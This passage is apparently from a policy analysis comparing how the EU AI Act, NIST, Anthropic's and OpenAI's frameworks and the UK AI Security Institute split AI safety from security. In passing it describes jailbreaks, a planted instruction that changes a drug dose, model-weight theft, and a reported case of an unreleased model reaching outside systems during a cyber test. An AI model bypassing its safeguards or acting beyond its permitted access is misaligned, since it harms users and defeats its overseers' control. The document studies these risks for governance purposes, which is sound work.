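Suppose the assistant counted as high-risk because it was also a medical device. The wrong dose would be a health risk under Article 9 and an accuracy problem under Article 15, and the stolen mail would be a cybersecurity problem. The film-script trick is harder to place. Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, but the person typing the request is an ordinary user with an account. The trick may fit better under foreseeable misuse in Article 9. *Robustness and Cybersecurity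 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding provisions for general-purpose models.

The Act does connect the two kinds of work, because Article 9 requires providers to consider how measures taken under different requirements affect one another. If a hold on outgoing mail delayed a warning about an overdose, the provider would have to address the delay in its risk management.

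However, the cybersecurity evidence may come from a separate process. Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, a system can meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of digital products, to the extent that its declaration of conformity shows this. The assessment under that law should also consider outsiders' attempts to interfere with the AI system. The provider signs the declaration for the whole product, so one signature can cover both kinds of work even if different specialists produced the evidence.

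Nobody can yet say how well this works, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, National Law Review reports. They will apply to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

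The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines more of the assurance work. Its "Safety and Security" chapter applies to developers of the most capable models and covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. A developer that follows the chapter writes one framework, plus a report for each model, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. But the chapter has separate commitments for safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and security mitigations, which protect the model from theft. It would not normally cover incidents as small as one wrong dose or one stolen mailbox.

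In May 2026, OpenAI published a single framework explaining how its safety and security practices fit the EU code and a California law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). A shared chapter thus makes it easier for a company to describe safety and security together, but the company can still assign them to different people.

### NIST's separate characteristics

NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Qi and colleagues note that it recommends learning from fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, but refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security. NIST also publishes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a separate security document.

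The assistant's pharmacists and security engineers would each recognise the guidance meant for them. The framework still gives them a common procedure for identifying, measuring and managing risks, and it makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. It is voluntary and sets no pass marks, so each organisation chooses its own tolerance for wrong doses and stolen mail, and decides what evidence is enough.

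Separate headings for safety and security help keep safety from crowding out security on paper, because a company that fills in only the safety part leaves the security part visibly blank. They help less with a planted instruction that changes a drug dose, because the company must recognize on its own that the problem belongs under both headings.

### Anthropic's two routes to the same harm

Of these arrangements, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, comes closest to a single assurance case. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's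 weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters.

One argument makes sense here because an attacker needs only one of the two routes. Suppose a particular group has a 10% chance of getting the help it wants through a jailbreak and a 1% chance of getting it by stealing the weights. If the group can try only one route, it will try the jailbreak, and even perfect protection of the weights would leave its chance of success at 10%. Two teams that each reported good progress on their own route might not notice this. (The percentages are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate them.)

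The protections themselves remain separate. The policy recommends countering misuse of the product by limiting the model's behaviour or detecting violations quickly, with a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get round these protections. It recommends countering theft with measures such as central control of third-party applications and software updates.

The October 2024 plans that Anthropic (2026) keeps on the policy's web page show that deployment safeguards and security involve different work and require different expertise. The plans for deployment safeguards included real-time checks of prompts and answers, slower checks by more capable models, and rapid responses to new jailbreaks. The security plans included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders, and sweeping offices for surveillance devices.

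Separate standards can also make changes easier to see. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Because deployment had its own standard, readers could tell which protection Anthropic had narrowed, which a single "safety" rating might have hidden.

Those standards belonged to earlier versions of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version specified the protections required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the policy's recommendations now depend more on argument than on fixed levels.

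The main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It has to describe the threats, test results, and protections in three areas: security, deployment safeguards and alignment. It then assesses each threat, gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the company brings in outside reviewers, it may give different sections to different specialists, so no one person has to judge the whole report.

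Khlaaf and Myers West would object to letting a company decide what risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Anthropic's policy contains no comparable number. It says outside bodies should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Anthropic has committed to outside review in some circumstances. For now, though, its own executives normally decide.

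The policy also leaves out ordinary content harms, which Anthropic addresses through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, so a Risk Report would probably not mention the wrong painkiller dose. Here "safety and security" covers two ways malicious people could cause a catastrophe, which are much easier to combine than a parent's dosing question and a stolen mailbox.

### What each arrangement shares

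The table compares the arrangements on the six things an organisation can share.

| | Chinese standard | EU rules for high-risk AI | EU code for general-purpose AI | NIST framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | One word for safety and security | Separate terms for robustness and cybersecurity | Common terms for risk, separate ones for mitigations | Common terms for risk, separate characteristics | Common terms for threats, separate ones for protections |
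| Risk register | Content risks only | Article 9 process, which must consider interactions | Shared for large-scale risks | Left to the organisation | Shared for catastrophic risks |
| Analysis and tests | Separate | Separate requirements | Mostly separate | Separate | Mostly separate |
| Acceptance criterion | Percentages for content, mainly records for security | Separate requirements | Shared judgement | Left to the organisation | Shared judgement, without a number |
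| Reporting channel | One for public complaints, none specifically for vulnerabilities | Serious incidents go to the authorities | One for serious incidents | Left to the organisation | Staff can report breaches of the policy |
| Sign-off | Nobody named for overall risk | The provider, in a declaration of conformity | The developer assigns responsibility | Executives | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

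The AI rules and frameworks that most fully combine content harms and security failures do so in the report and the final decision. None of them replaces content tests and security tests with a single method. The industrial standards for cars and aircraft similarly keep separate methods.

OpenAI's structure is similar to Anthropic's at the top. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and the board's "Safety and Security Committee" oversees the decisions.

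### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer links with defence scientists and the national cybersecurity centre.

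This was narrower than the government had promised in 2023. When the institute opened, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that, before the renaming, the institute's remit also covered wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safety measures work.

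Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name better reflected the team's existing priorities and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. He said his department would handle such matters elsewhere, for example through a programme called the fairness innovation challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a letter to a select committee, he also said the change matched what the public expected of the institute (UK Parliament, 2025).

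Critics doubted that other programmes would fill the gap. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute was more concerned about the partnership with defence scientists, because advanced models have security weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security.

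The two sides disagree less about the facts than it might seem. If the institute had done little work on bias, Kyle could say that its work would not change, and critics could still complain that the government had abandoned a promise. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) describes an institute that had set out to tackle weapons risks and loss of control of very capable AI. This fits Hogarth's account reasonably well, but it doesn't contradict Sunak's original promise.

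The institute kept working on some content harms under its new name. It gave more attention to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and continued to test guardrails, including OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The announcement dropped a kind of content harm that can occur without criminal intent, such as a hiring system ranking women lower because of its training data. The assistant's wrong dose is the same broad kind of harm, although the government didn't mention medical advice.

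### How strong the evidence of crowding out is

Qi and colleagues support the premise by counting words in Meta's Llama 2 report, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. They also say that such reports seldom discuss vulnerability to attack systematically. This observation is more useful than the word count, which has several weaknesses.

A word count measures only vocabulary, so if Meta's staff had tested a hundred jailbreaks and written them up under the heading "safety", the work would have counted as attention to safety. Developers commonly use the word that way. Qi and colleagues themselves describe how companies use examples from red teaming in what the companies call safety training.

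The choice of report also affects the count. Meta let people download Llama 2's weights, so it had much less reason to discuss preventing their theft, which is one of the main security subjects in Anthropic's policy. The count also doesn't show how often the words would appear if Meta had run two separate processes, or how many security problems the company missed. A report focused on one subject might rarely mention another, even if nobody had neglected it.

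US regulators had to add specific cybersecurity duties to medical device manufacturers' general duty to manage risk. This history is better evidence because it concerns what manufacturers had to do rather than which words they used. The Chinese standard is also better evidence, since its pass marks affect how providers spend their time. But it sets more precise requirements for content than for security, even though a cybersecurity committee proposed it, so the name of a process evidently doesn't determine which concern suffers.

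The opposite happened in the British renaming, where some content harms lost their place to security. This only partly supports the premise that one concern crowds out the other, because ministers chose the new priorities openly and could have dropped bias from a separate institute just as easily. Crowding out is usually less deliberate, as when a manager keeps postponing bias tests because the security team has an urgent problem.

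Content harms and security failures may also both be handled poorly if Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI companies' looser use of safety terms has lowered the standard for both. If a developer has only a vague argument that its model is "safe", splitting that argument into two vague ones would not help much.

Better evidence would compare similar organisations, or one organisation before and after it merged its teams, on how many specialists each side had, how many tests they ran and how long serious findings stayed open. If security findings took twice as long to fix after the merger, while dosing errors took as long as before, that would support the premise far more than any count of words. For now, the premise is plausible, and the evidence suggests that the neglected side is often the one without its own explicit requirements.

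### Gaps between separate owners

The usual objection to separate owners is that they leave gaps, and Britain's institute offers a small example. The government had said that other bodies would handle bias, and Birtwistle's complaint was essentially that nobody had made clear whether any of them would test advanced models for it. The Fairness Innovation Challenge might, but funding a programme is different from examining each important new model before release, as a testing institute can.

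A better-documented case is OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in, when the staff who handled an outage didn't know about the agents' message board. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model had reached outside systems in a cyber test. It was also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, and began preparing a new version of its framework.

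These measures combine ordinary network security with the study of model behaviour, which suggests that neither group of specialists could have fixed the problem alone. OpenAI already had a board committee for both safety and security and one advisory group for its safeguards, but joint oversight at the top did not ensure that the people restarting a failed service knew what the people watching the agents had seen. A rule requiring a single signature or report would not have ensured it either, unless someone had also specified which findings staff must pass on, to whom and how soon.

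Separate ownership can also affect legal responsibility. Qi and colleagues suggest that, under US law, a company that installed no guardrails could be liable when its model causes tangible harm. If the company followed good practice and a user bypassed the guardrails, the user's action might break the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that the law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreed good practice for defending against attacks.

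A company therefore has some reason to describe a doubtful failure as an attack. Suppose its assistant tells a teenager how to forge a prescription after a mildly misleading request. If one executive is responsible for both kinds of failure, they may be tempted to blame the teenager and leave the weak guardrail unfixed. If two teams are responsible, each may say the case belongs to the other. The company could reduce both problems by having someone outside the two teams review disputed cases, and by requiring the team that receives a report to keep it until another team accepts it.
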